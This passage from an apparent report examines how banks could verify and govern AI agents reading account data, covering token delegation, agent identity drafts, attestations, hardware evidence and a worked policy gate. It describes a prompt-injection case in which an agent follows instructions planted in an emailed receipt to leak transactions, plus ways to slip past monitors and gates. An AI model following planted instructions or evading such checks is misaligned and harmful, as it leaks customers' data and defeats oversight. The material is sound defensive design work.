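Suppose the other company's categorising agent needs to read September's outgoing payments from the bank itself. It should not simply borrow the budgeting agent's token. The operator's software can send the bank's authorization server its own token, proof of the second agent's identity and a description of the narrower access it wants. If the server agrees, it issues a new token in which the `act` field holds both agents, the current one on the outside:

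```json
"act": {
  "sub": "https://sorter.example/agents/categories",
  "act": { "sub": "https://budgetco.example/agents/payday" }
}
```

When one agent passes work to another, the customer in `sub` stays the same, but access should shrink to what the new agent asked for and the previous agent already had. For example, a budgeting agent has access to one account for 90 days, and the second agent gets only the outgoing payments for September. If the second agent brings in a third, the third cannot get August's payments, even though the customer's original consent covers them.

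Token exchange allows this narrowing but does not require it, so the bank's server has to enforce it. The bank also needs a precise way to express the limits, because a scope such as "accounts" cannot be narrowed further. Where a scope is too coarse, FAPI recommends Rich Authorization Requests, a more detailed request format.

Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting the bank. This saves time when agents delegate often, but the bank may not know how many copies exist.

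Withdrawing access is harder than granting it because a token exchange does not link the old token to the new one. If the customer withdraws her consent, the second agent's token may keep working until it expires. The bank can build that link itself or issue very short-lived tokens. The example token in the exchange standard lasts one minute. South also suggests limiting the number of calls a token allows, because an agent can do a lot before a token expires.

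The exchange standard also limits what a bank's governance gate can take into account. When deciding on access, a recipient may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier agents in the chain are "informational only". If the categorising agent making the call had passed a prompt-injection test but the budgeting agent before it had not, a bank following the standard could not refuse the call because of the budgeting agent.

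*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, proposes six ways to carry a chain of agents, which would fill part of this gap. Either the authorization server asserts the chain, or each agent also signs a proof of its own step. In both cases, the recipient may see the whole chain, a selection or only the current agent. A bank whose policy depends on the earlier agents would need to see them, but the full list also reveals which companies the operator works with.

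The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expires after six months unless renewed. It is not a standard, and this version expires on 17 December 2026. Even if the IETF adopted it, the chain would record only agents that act on a token. If the budgeting agent reads the transactions itself and sends them to the categorising agent, the bank's chain shows only the budgeting agent, because the categorising agent never calls the bank.

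### What works today

South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when the user is present and the agent operates within a single trust domain, where one organisation controls identities and permissions. The clearest example is a company that gives its staff an AI assistant for internal systems. Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls* describes a product of this type from Okta, which manages staff logins, and TrueFoundry. It replaces broad, long-lived API credentials with short-lived tokens tied to an employee's identity and to one task. The employer decides who gets access and can revoke it.

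South also considers the simplest consumer case achievable. The customer approves the budgeting agent on her bank's consent screen, and the agent reads her transactions while she waits. The operator and the bank are separate organisations, but both can rely on the regulator's register to establish trust. Most MCP servers have no such register to rely on.

Several common situations remain difficult:

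- **The customer is away.** An agent may need further approval hours after she gave the instruction. Approval on her phone, through a method known as CIBA, lets the agent get on with other work meanwhile and can show her what it wants and why. Reflexive approval remains a risk.
- **The agent runs on someone else's machines.** A company can issue identities automatically to software on its own servers because it can check what is running there. A bank cannot inspect an operator's servers, so that kind of proof stops at the company boundary.
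- **Several people share an agent.** A couple might use one agent to manage a joint account and their separate savings. OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, and no widely used protocol covers an agent that serves several people with different permissions.
- **The customer wants privacy.** The same identifier that lets a bank trace an agent could let companies follow it, and its user, from one service to another. Cryptographic methods can prove a single fact without revealing an identity, but fitting them into existing identity standards and regulation remains a significant challenge.

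The OpenID Foundation wrote in October 2025 that current methods work because today's agents are simple, follow predictable patterns and need frequent human oversight. An agent that runs for hours without supervision does not meet those conditions.

### Proposals for agent identity

Several authors have since proposed standard ways to describe an agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing standards supply the pieces, including the `act` field, but no consistent way to combine them. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026.

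The draft *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) adds fields about agents to OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that provides information about who a user is. The required fields are `agent_id`, which identifies the agent, and `agent_owner`, which identifies the person or organisation that controls it. A provider must confirm that the owner is a valid, active entity before granting access to protected data. Optional fields cover the agent's permitted actions, the result of a sanctions check and a trust score from 0 to 100.

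The trust score would give a bank little useful information, although it looks closest to a governance condition. Sharif lets each identity issuer decide how to calculate the score, so a 72 may mean different things from different issuers. The suggested factors include transaction history, disputes and the strength of the identity check, but Sharif does not mention safety testing.

Sharif's draft also groups agents into five levels, from L0 to L4. An agent can read data at L1 with only an API key or a shared secret, while financial transactions start at L3. That ordering makes sense for a payments firm worried about theft, but reading account records can also do lasting harm, and L1 requires less than FAPI requires of any client. The draft is an individual submission, and its stated expiry date was 27 September 2026.

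Many systems identify an agent by its web address, so its identity changes when the operator moves it to another server. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a permanent name that identifies the organisation vouching for the agent, describes the agent's task and includes a unique identifier. The organisation also signs an attestation, a statement that the named agent may perform the listed tasks until a certain time. A bank can check the signature with a public key from the organisation's website.

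The attestation has an optional field for its intended audience. If the field lists only one bank's API, every other provider must reject the attestation, so nobody can reuse a copy elsewhere. If the field is empty, any provider may accept the attestation. Rodriguez recommends filling it in for access to sensitive data, which would include everything the budgeting agent reads.

The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. In its tests, the naming scheme could describe all 369 tools taken from five agent frameworks, and a simulation with 10,000 registered agents returned the correct search results. The tests also measured how quickly software can process the names, but did not involve a bank. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper*, instead proposes that a central registry vouch for agents, but leaves cooperation between separate registries to future work.

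A permanent name can hide a change of AI model, which is a drawback for governance. In Rodriguez's scheme, the name changes if the agent's task or sponsoring organisation changes, but not if the operator replaces the model. Sharif's draft has no field for the model either. South recommends including the model, its provider and its version in an agent's identity. This would let the bank notice if the model changed under a consent with no expiry date, though the bank would still rely on the operator to report the change.

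### Agents that do not announce themselves

All of these methods depend on the operator's cooperation. An agent that signs in through the bank's website with the customer's password presents no token and no `act` field, so it looks like the customer.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, would let a browser agent sign its web requests. Its backers include Cloudflare and Vercel, which run large parts of the web's infrastructure. The signature identifies the platform the agent runs on but doesn't prove that the customer gave permission. An operator that expects the bank to block its agent also has little reason to sign.

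Banks can look for undeclared agents by monitoring behaviour during a session. Biometric Update reports that the fraud-detection company BioCatch sells a tool that looks for unusual behaviour, synthetic inputs (clicks and keystrokes generated by software) and signs of the infrastructure that agents run on. One such sign might be a session that comes from a data centre when the customer normally uses a phone at home.

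Most of the figures on undeclared agents come from companies that sell protection against them. BioCatch says nearly half of the agent interactions it detected in its customers' sessions took place during account opening, but agents that only read transactions may be harder to detect. BioCatch also cites a survey in which 80% of banking leaders said they had encountered attacks involving AI agents. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud and identity checks, says agent traffic rose by more than 750% in the first half of 2026. Without the starting level, we can't tell whether agents make up more than a small share of traffic.

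These figures don't measure how often detection goes wrong, which matters because most sessions are probably still human. If, hypothetically, 100 of 10,000 sessions involved agents, a tool that caught 95% of agents and wrongly flagged 2% of people would flag 95 agents and 198 people. About two-thirds of the flagged sessions would belong to real customers. Some of them might have disabilities and use software to control the screen, which also generates synthetic clicks. A bank could ask flagged customers to complete an extra check, but blocking them all would shut out many people.

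Even when detection shows that an agent is present, it doesn't show which agent it is, who runs it or what the customer allowed. LexisNexis is trying to cover more of this with a service it calls "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks run on people. The service is meant to work out whom an agent represents, whether it has permission and whether its behaviour fits that permission, so that the bank can approve, challenge or reject the action. LexisNexis says one global financial institution has already used its detection to stop an agent from carrying out sensitive transactions, but it presents the wider service partly as a plan.

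KYAPay uses the same phrase for something different. The agent's operator goes through an identity check in advance, and the agent carries the result in a token, which gives the bank a signed statement it can check. LexisNexis draws conclusions about an agent from the outside and provides no such statement.

### What a verified identity leaves open

Suppose the budgeting agent passes every identity check, so the bank knows the operator, the agent and the customer, and has a valid proof for each call. The agent then opens an emailed receipt and follows instructions planted in it to send the transaction list to an outside address. Every call it made to the bank was genuine and within the customer's consent.

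If the bank learned of the leak, it could trace the agent to its operator, but it could not have known beforehand that the operator had never tested the agent against planted instructions. Prasad and colleagues expressly exclude from their draft the safety of what agents send one another and the business rules for granting access. A signed chain of agents would show the bank who had handled the request, but not whether any of them was well run.

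## Proving that the agent meets governance conditions

Once the bank knows who runs the budgeting agent, it can ask how they run it. It might set conditions like these:

- The operator has a current registration with a financial regulator.
- A named person at the operator answers for the agent.
- The operator has declared which AI model and version the agent uses and which tools it can call.
- The operator deletes the transactions after 30 days and shares them only with its model supplier.
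- The agent has passed an independent test of resistance to planted instructions within the past six months.
- A person approves certain uses, such as sending transactions to another company.
- The operator has no unresolved security incident involving the agent.

In Europe, the regulator would probably have to set most of these conditions, because the law limits what banks can add. The problem of proving that an agent meets them is the same whoever sets them.

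Conditions need exact wording before anyone can check them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The test condition above fails this standard because it doesn't name the test, the version of the agent or the pass mark. A checkable condition would be: "On 12 August 2026, Lab A ran test set 3 against version 2.4 of the agent, with the model, instructions and tools on file. The agent followed fewer than 1% of the planted instructions, and Lab A holds the results."

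A pass mark also needs a baseline. Zhao benchmarked tools that spot agents with more access than their task requires. One set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601.

### Four kinds of proof

There are four main kinds of evidence that an agent meets these conditions. In each case, a valid signature gives the bank some information, but the signed statement can still be outdated or untrue.

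| Proof | Who signs | What the bank may conclude | How it goes stale | How it can be false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | The operator | The operator made this statement and is responsible for it | The operator changes the agent but not the statement | The operator lies or is mistaken |
| Audit certificate | An audit firm or certification body | An outside examiner found the requirement met at the time of the audit | The agent changes between audits | The examiner saw selected records or missed a fault |
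| Fresh attestation | A body that holds the fact, such as a regulator or testing lab | That body confirmed the fact minutes ago | The fact changes before the statement expires | The body's records are wrong, or a thief has its signing key |
| Hardware evidence | A key that the chip maker or cloud provider vouches for | The machine started the exact code that matches a known fingerprint | The operator loads or changes something after the measurement | The code is flawed, or someone has broken the chip's protection |

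### The operator's declaration

An operator can easily declare that its agent meets every condition on the list. How far a declaration can be trusted depends largely on what the operator would lose by making a false one. A registered firm could lose its registration, but a hobbyist who publishes an agent online has little to lose.

Someone can test a declaration by comparing it with records of what the agent did. Zhao would check the model and tool identifiers logged during real runs, and the versions of any approval step, against the documentation in force at the time. Operators have no standard place to document approval steps. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work.

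Many operators offer signed logs as stronger evidence. A signature can show that nobody has changed the entries since the operator signed them, but it cannot reveal an event that the operator never logged. Zhao proves this formally, and the budgeting agent can serve as an example. Suppose two operators have identical logs, but one sent the transactions only to its model supplier, while the other also sent them to an advertiser and did not log it. A bank that sees only the logs cannot clear the first operator without also clearing the second, so it has to treat both operators' claims as undecided.

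Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers omitted or invented entries 28 times in the logs that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, detected none of these changes, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

To check the operator's claims, the bank needs a second record that the operator does not write. The bank's own API log already provides one for reads, but the bank usually has none for onward sharing. One authenticated leak would show that the operator broke its promise about sharing, but confirming that it kept the promise takes independent records that would have shown any leak.

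### The auditor's certificate

An auditor can inspect the operator's systems and the bank cannot, but the bank still needs to know what the auditor examined. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is evidence of a firm's process for governing its systems. Checking whether a particular system keeps to its mandate requires a separate engagement, which an auditor can carry out under ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial audits. A bank deciding whether to trust the agent "payday" needs evidence from that separate engagement.

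Certificates for management systems typically last three years, with lighter checks each year. An operator could replace its AI model several times in that period and keep the certificate as long as it followed its own procedures.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit, and who could have falsified the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. On evidence, an agent's own account gets 0, and logs that its provider controls get 1. Records with an outside witness, which expose later tampering, get 2. Records produced inside protected hardware, which also guard against fabrication when the record is created, get 3.

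Shared components matter because auditors have begun to use AI agents themselves. If the auditing agent and the budgeting agent run on the same family of models, planted text that fools one will tend to fool the other. More auditing agents of the same kind add little. If the mistakes of *n* auditing agents have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

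With ρ at 0.5, ten auditing agents are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent from the same model family and logs from the provider. They calculated that it would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They based this figure on assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, rather than on measurements from real audits.

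Genuine evidence can also cover less than it appears to. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded digital fingerprints of web pages with a tool that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. The tool returned exactly that many bytes for 74 addresses, so a correctly signed fingerprint may cover only the start of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander would require each record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. The same details would improve the prompt-injection test. If the lab planted instructions only in payment references, the result is weak evidence of how an agent that also opens emailed receipts would behave.

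### Fresh attestations and "Governing Actions, Not Agents"

Instead of relying on an old certificate, the bank can ask for a new statement each time. Jakob Salfeld-Nebgen builds a whole scheme on this idea in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, the paper behind the software deployment example. He starts from how institutions govern doctors, judges and financial officers. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. Salfeld-Nebgen applies the same approach to agents:

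1. The agent declares its intent, meaning the specific action it wants to take. A central hub replies with a random identifier for that intent and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts an independent attester for each item. The attester checks one fact, then signs a statement containing the fact, the intent identifier, an expiry time and the attester's own name.
3. The agent submits the statements, and the hub checks them against the intent identifier, the expiry times and public keys that it registered in advance.
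4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the verified facts. It refuses by default, so the action goes ahead only if the policy explicitly permits it. The hub then either carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow credential for it, and it logs the decision.

The agent only delivers the attesters' statements. It cannot forge one because it does not have their signing keys, and it cannot reuse one from an earlier request because the signature covers the intent identifier.

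For software deployment, the policy requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewer approvals and no serious known vulnerabilities. For prescribing, the patient must be an adult and the prescriber's licence must cover that class of drug. If the patient has transferred, the agent must also present a signed receipt showing that the release of her medical records went through the same checks.

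Salfeld-Nebgen does not apply the scheme to financial data, so the following version is an adaptation. The bank acts as the hub. The budgeting agent declares that it wants to read one account's transactions from 3 July to 30 September 2026. The bank replies with the identifier `int-5c90` and asks for three statements: from the regulator, that the operator's registration is current; from a testing lab, that the agent passed the prompt-injection test; and from an incident register, that no incident is open. The lab's statement might contain these invented values:

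```json
{
  "source_id": "lab-a.example",
  "intent_id": "int-5c90",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T09:05:00Z",
  "payload": {
    "agent": "https://budgetco.example/agents/payday",
    "configuration_hash": "3be1...a07",
    "injection_test_passed": true,
    "tested_on": "2026-08-12"
  },
  "signature": "(Lab A's signature over the fields above)"
}
```

If the lab signs its statement at 09:00 on 7 October, the statement expires five minutes later, but the test took place eight weeks earlier. The expiry limits how long the bank can rely on the statement but not how old the test can be, so the bank's policy needs a separate rule for `tested_on`. The scheme also needs a lab that will answer live queries about every agent it has tested. A shared incident register that could answer such queries would probably have to be built first.

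A larger weakness of the adaptation is that the bank cannot see the operator's servers, so it does not know whether the agent now calling has the same configuration as the copy Lab A tested in August. The `configuration_hash` identifies only the tested copy. Unless the operator can supply hardware evidence, the bank has only the operator's declaration that the two match. In the deployment example, by contrast, the company's own services check the software that is about to go live.

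Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits that apply here too. The hub verifies that an attester signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. A fact can change before the statement about it expires. The policy may be wrong. An agent can also request a permitted action for a bad reason, or split a harmful goal into steps that each pass. He has published a proof of concept, but the paper contains no performance measurements or trial in a working organisation. He also warns that collecting several statements for each action may add too much overhead for routine, high-volume operations. A bank could reduce that overhead by accepting one intent for a whole task rather than one per call.

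### Evidence from hardware

An agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). Some processors and cloud services can help to close this gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a machine that even its operating system cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the method. Applied to the bank, it works as follows:

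1. The bank sends the operator's machine a random number.
2. The machine has already computed a hash of the software it loaded into the protected area. It signs that hash together with the bank's number, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The bank checks the signature and its own number, which rules out a replay of old evidence. It then compares the hash with that of software it has approved.

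The hash is useful only if the bank knows which software it identifies, and most operators keep their code private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that an operator can prove that its private code ran, but this alone doesn't show that the code has any particular safety property. A zero-knowledge proof can show that private code has such a property without revealing the code, but it doesn't show that the same code is now running. The survey suggests that an AI model inside the protected area could inspect the private code and release only a score. The bank would then depend on that model scoring the code correctly.

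Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, avoid the problem by limiting the hardware evidence to a public guardrail, which is software that screens an agent's messages and actions. They put the guardrail into the protected area and run the private agent behind it, so the evidence doesn't cover the agent itself. In their tests on Amazon's cloud, the checks caught every simulated attempt to change the guardrail's code, the signed evidence or the agent's response.

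Running the system this way increased response times by 34% on average. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a basic one, mostly because the protected area needed extra memory.

Jin and colleagues' proof that their guardrail ran was much more reliable than the guardrail itself, a content filter that caught only 54% of unsafe messages. They therefore warn developers not to present the proof as a proof of safety. A malicious operator could also study the public guardrail and practise getting past it.

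Their agent also used a model on another company's servers. The hardware evidence shows which service the software called, but not which model that service ran. A budgeting agent with a rented model would have the same problem, and the bank would have to rely on the supplier's statement of the model version. *AI Identity* describes a separate method, SVIP, for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output.

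In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) also ran the models inside protected hardware, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. They designed KNOX for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where regulators can observe an AI system before its release. For each request, a planning model lists the expected tool calls before the working agent reads any outside text. A monitor blocks any call that differs from the list. The system records every call and decision in a hash chain, and the hardware signs the result so that several regulators can check it independently.

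The monitor blocked every off-plan tool call and allowed every permitted one. It was less accurate at judging whether a disclosure broke privacy law, because it relied on another AI model to decide. It blocked all the unlawful disclosures for two of the three agent models, but only 81.8% for the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures.

KNOX added less than 1% to running time, not counting the overhead of protected hardware, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks. The simulated tools returned placeholder responses, so the experiment provides little evidence of how KNOX would perform with a real bank API.

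Two gaps remain in KNOX's evidence. The hardware signs the machine's state at launch but doesn't directly sign the filters that KNOX sets up for each request, so the signature alone doesn't prove that they were in place. Duddu and colleagues also exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have used such access to extract secrets from protected hardware by intercepting its memory traffic. An operator that owns its servers has the same access, and the bank wants to check that operator's honesty.

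### Certified components and readiness scores

In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, McCann (2026) certifies a component of an agent system instead of the machine it runs on. McCann works for Mashin, a company whose system uses the method. His components run in WebAssembly, a restricted code format in which a program can use only the functions its host provides. The host provides none that can reach the network or files directly, so a component can only propose to access them. A separate program checks the proposal and carries it out.

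A certifier signs a certificate containing hashes of the component and of a list of the functions it uses. Before the component first runs, a gate checks the signature, recomputes the hash and independently reads the list of functions from the code. It rejects a component that uses any function not on an approved list. If someone changes the component, its hash no longer matches the one in the certificate, so the certificate no longer applies to it.

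McCann built and tested four components. For checking a certificate on two full-size components, he reports a median of 49 to 53 microseconds in his results tables but 39 to 42 in his abstract. Both are far shorter than the time an AI model takes to respond. To convince another organisation, the machine that ran the component adds a second signature, and the recipient decides which certifiers and software versions to accept. McCann does not prove that the guarantees hold when one organisation's system calls another's.

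The certificate also doesn't cover data leaks, the risk that matters most to a bank. A component could put a customer's transactions into a web address that it asks the system to visit and still be certified. Stopping this depends on the program that checks proposals. The scheme also has no dedicated way to revoke a certificate quickly, which would matter if someone stole the certifier's key.

Readiness scores combine many facts into one number. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions and other context (Q), its compliance evidence (C) and the firm's governance controls (G). With equal weights, the combined score is the geometric mean:

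(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

A single low mark lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. One healthcare agent scored 3, 30, 56 and 51 in the four areas, which gives an ordinary average of 35 but a geometric mean of 22.5. Certain failures, such as a critical safety failure, cap the final score below the release threshold. Missing evidence in any area also blocks release until someone supplies it.

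Bousetouane scored 12 versions of agents in finance and healthcare, then gave each one different test questions. The scores ranked nearly every version that passed above every version that failed (AUC 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking). But only four versions passed, and two of the eight that failed had scores of about 70 and 80 and no blocking fault. A bank using the release threshold of 65 would have admitted both. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software supplied the test questions, and no outside group ran this test.

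In a larger run of 10,000 test turns, the strongest model failed 49% of the deliberately difficult turns when it had weak instructions and loosely defined tools. With better instructions, guardrails and tool definitions, it failed 0.8%. A bank that knows only the declared model version therefore knows little about how the agent will behave, especially when a customer runs the agent on her own laptop and can change its instructions at any time. A useful declaration would also identify the instructions and tool settings, as the `configuration_hash` does in the lab's statement.

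### Which conditions can be proved

| Condition | Best proof in October 2026 | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed operator | Provable from the regulator's register and the operator's certificate | How the firm behaves |
| Customer approved the read | Provable from the bank's own consent record | Whether she understood it |
| Model version and tool list | Provable only if the model and the software around it run as known code in protected hardware; otherwise the operator's or supplier's word | Whether the agent is safe |
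| Prompt-injection test | The lab's word | Whether the lab tested the version now calling |
| Named accountable person | The word of the operator or regulator | Whether that person has real control |
| No open incident | The word of the operator or a register | Incidents that nobody has found or reported |
| Retention and onward sharing | The word of the operator or an auditor | Copies outside the systems the auditor examined |
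| Person approves later uses | The word of the operator, unless an independent system records each approval | Whether the approver understood |
| The agent's aims | No known method of proof | Everything |

The bank records the customer's consent itself, but the operator's software would usually record her approval for sending the data elsewhere. Under a draft IETF standard that Zhao quotes, confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A separate authorization server could instead record her approval and tie it to the recipient and the exact data.

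None of the methods described here can establish the agent's aims. A hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, identifies the model but doesn't reveal what goals it will pursue. Tests show only how the agent behaved under test conditions.

### Whether conduct at the boundary is enough

Salfeld-Nebgen's main argument is that the bank need not know the agent's aims if it controls what the agent can do. This is somewhat persuasive for reading data, because the token and consent record limit the budgeting agent to one account and 90 days, whatever its aims. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends the idea with AEGIS, a proposed system for agents on high-performance computing clusters. AEGIS attests which code an agent runs and whether its observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job.

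Strictly controlling an agent's conduct can take away the flexibility that makes it useful. KNOX blocks any call that was not in the original plan, including harmless ones. If the budgeting agent found an unexplained direct debit and asked for more detail, KNOX would block the request unless the planner had foreseen it. Duddu and colleagues accept this limitation because regulators in a sandbox can learn from how often an agent departs from its plan, but customers would be less patient with blocked requests.

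Looser limits can also let a series of permitted reads add up to more access than the customer intended. Each request for another month of transactions might pass, but together they could reveal years of her financial history.

Control at the boundary is also weaker for reading data than for making payments. A bank can prevent a loss by refusing a fraudulent payment, but when it releases transaction data, any harm happens later on the operator's servers, after the request has passed all the bank's checks.

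## How a gate reaches its decision, with a worked request

A gate evaluates a request and some signed statements and returns an answer, ideally within a second. Engineers usually split this work between two pieces of software. An enforcement point holds the request while a decision point applies the policy and supplies the answer. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard way for the two to communicate. This OpenID Foundation standard leaves the choice of policy language open, so a bank can rewrite its rules, or rent the decision point from another firm, without rebuilding its API.

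### The decision, step by step

Two published procedures provide most of the steps a bank would need. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, gives pseudocode for the Open Agent Passport, a gate that checks each tool call an agent makes. Hawkins (2026), in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents*, lists checks to run before an agent's payment settles. Adapted to a bank that releases data, the procedure looks like this:

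1. Check the operator's certificate, the token, the key proof and the consent record, as for any app. Refuse if the request goes beyond them.
2. Look up the policy for this operation. Refuse if there is none.
3. Check whether the bank has suspended the operator or the agent.
4. Verify the signature on each statement with public keys that the bank registered in advance. Discard any statement that fails.
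5. Match each remaining statement to the request. It must carry the right intent identifier and concern the right operator, agent and configuration.
6. Check the dates. The statement must not have expired, its attester must not have withdrawn it, and the fact behind it must be recent enough.
7. Compare the established facts with the list that the policy requires, and note what is missing.
8. Apply the rules and return one of five answers: release, release less, ask for more evidence, refer to a person, or refuse.

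The gate discards forged, borrowed and expired statements before it applies the rules. Some rules may still rely on the operator's own declarations, which the gate cannot verify.

At step 7, the policy may need a statement that the agent passed a test. The gate may lack that statement because the agent failed, nobody asked the lab, or the lab's server is down. Hawkins requires payment software to report "refused" separately from "could not be evaluated". If the two look alike, nobody can tell an outage from a policy decision, and he warns that this creates pressure to let requests through whenever a check fails. The gate still releases nothing in either case.

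### A release and a refusal

The following policy for the budgeting agent, including its notation, is invented. It ignores the legal limits on what a UK or EU bank may demand.

```yaml
policy: read-account-transactions
version: 7
no_matching_policy: refuse
all_requirements_met: release
requirements:
  - fact: operator.registration == "current"
    otherwise: refuse
  - fact: operator.open_incident == false
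    otherwise: refer_to_person
  - fact: >
      test.passed == true
      and test.configuration == agent.configuration
      and test.age_days <= 183
    otherwise: ask_for_evidence
  - fact: operator.shares_with_other_agents == false
    otherwise: release_basic_fields
```

If a request fails several requirements, the gate applies the strictest result.

At 09:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, the agent "payday" requests one account's transactions from 3 July to 30 September, under the intent identifier `int-5c90`. It attaches three signed statements: the regulator's that the operator's registration is current, the incident register's that no incident is open, and Lab A's that configuration `3be1...a07` passed the prompt-injection test on 12 August. The operator declares that "payday" now runs in that configuration and does not share transactions with any other agent.

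The token and consent record cover the request, and all three signatures are valid. Each statement names `int-5c90` and expires at 09:05. The test is 56 days old, within the 183-day limit. Every requirement is met, so the bank releases the transactions with the payees' names.

If the operator had declared that it sends the list to another company's categorising agent, the request would have failed the last requirement. The bank would then have released only the basic fields, which leave out who paid or received the money. The agent could not have categorised much from those fields, so the operator would probably categorise the list itself.

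A week later the operator moves "payday" to a newer AI model and correctly declares a new configuration, `9d42...c18`. The customer asks another question about her spending, and the agent returns with fresh statements. Lab A's statement is genuine and in date, but it covers the old configuration. The gate answers:

```json
{
  "decision": "more_evidence_needed",
  "intent_id": "int-71ae",
  "policy": "read-account-transactions/7",
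  "missing": [{
    "fact": "prompt_injection_test",
    "reason": "configuration_not_tested",
    "accepted_attesters": ["lab-a.example", "lab-b.example"],
    "maximum_age_days": 183
  }],
  "retry": "only_with_new_evidence"
}
```

The agent asks both labs, and neither has tested the new version. When the intent expires without the missing statement, the bank refuses the request. The agent can tell the customer why, and the operator can book a test.

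The bank cannot see which version is running, so an operator that dishonestly repeated the old configuration hash would have received the data. The gate refused this operator because it honestly reported the new hash.

### Refusals that an agent can act on

Uchibeke's gate returns a short code with each refusal, such as `oap.limit_exceeded`, along with a plain-language explanation. An agent can sometimes use this information to fix the problem itself, for example by replacing a statement that expired a minute ago.

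The `retry` field matters because, as Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) observe in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, a person reads an error and stops, whereas an agent in a loop may keep trying. Their system updates a single row for each type of unrecognised action, because a table with one row per attempt could grow without limit. A bank's gate would need similar protection, plus a cap on repeated requests for the same data.

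Detailed refusals also disclose the rule, and how much harm that does depends on who supplies the fact being checked. The bank can let anyone know that it wants a test from Lab A, because knowing this does not help a cheat produce Lab A's signature. But if the bank explains that it refuses any request whose stated purpose is marketing, the requester can state another purpose next time.

Vague refusals offer limited protection. Suppose the bank secretly caps the history it releases at some number of days between 1 and 365. An agent can halve the range with each request and find the cap in nine tries, even if the bank replies only yes or no. A refusal can also reveal something about the operator, such as an unresolved incident, to the companies that handle the agent's messages. The bank could send the agent a general code and give the details to the operator directly. The 2024 US rule would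 require it to tell the operator the reason for the refusal.

### Fixed rules

Banks would not normally invent a notation. The common choices are rules in a YAML file, much like the policy above, or a dedicated language such as Rego or Cedar. Microsoft accepts all three in its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source gateway that it described in April 2026 as a public preview. In Cedar, the test requirement might read:

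```
permit (principal, action == Action::"readTransactions", resource)
when {
  context.test_passed &&
  context.test_configuration == context.agent_configuration &&
  context.test_age_days <= 183
};
```

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the software around it has to determine whether a denial should lead to a request for evidence, a referral or an outright refusal.

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same facts, and an auditor can rerun them. Uchibeke allows only comparisons and checks of whether an item is on a list, with no loops or outside lookups, so the evaluation always finishes. A typical policy has three to eight rules. These limits rule out some sensible conditions. His example is a payment that needs a manager's approval, a recipient in the same country and an amount below the 30-day average.

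Another limitation, which Uchibeke and Microsoft both acknowledge, is that their systems judge each call separately and so cannot yet spot a harmful sequence of permitted calls. Uchibeke's draft of the next version keeps running totals for each agent. For account data, a bank could record the earliest date it has released under each consent and apply its limit to the total period released. An agent that asked for one more month at a time would then reach the same limit as one that asked for everything at once.

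### Letting a language model judge the purpose

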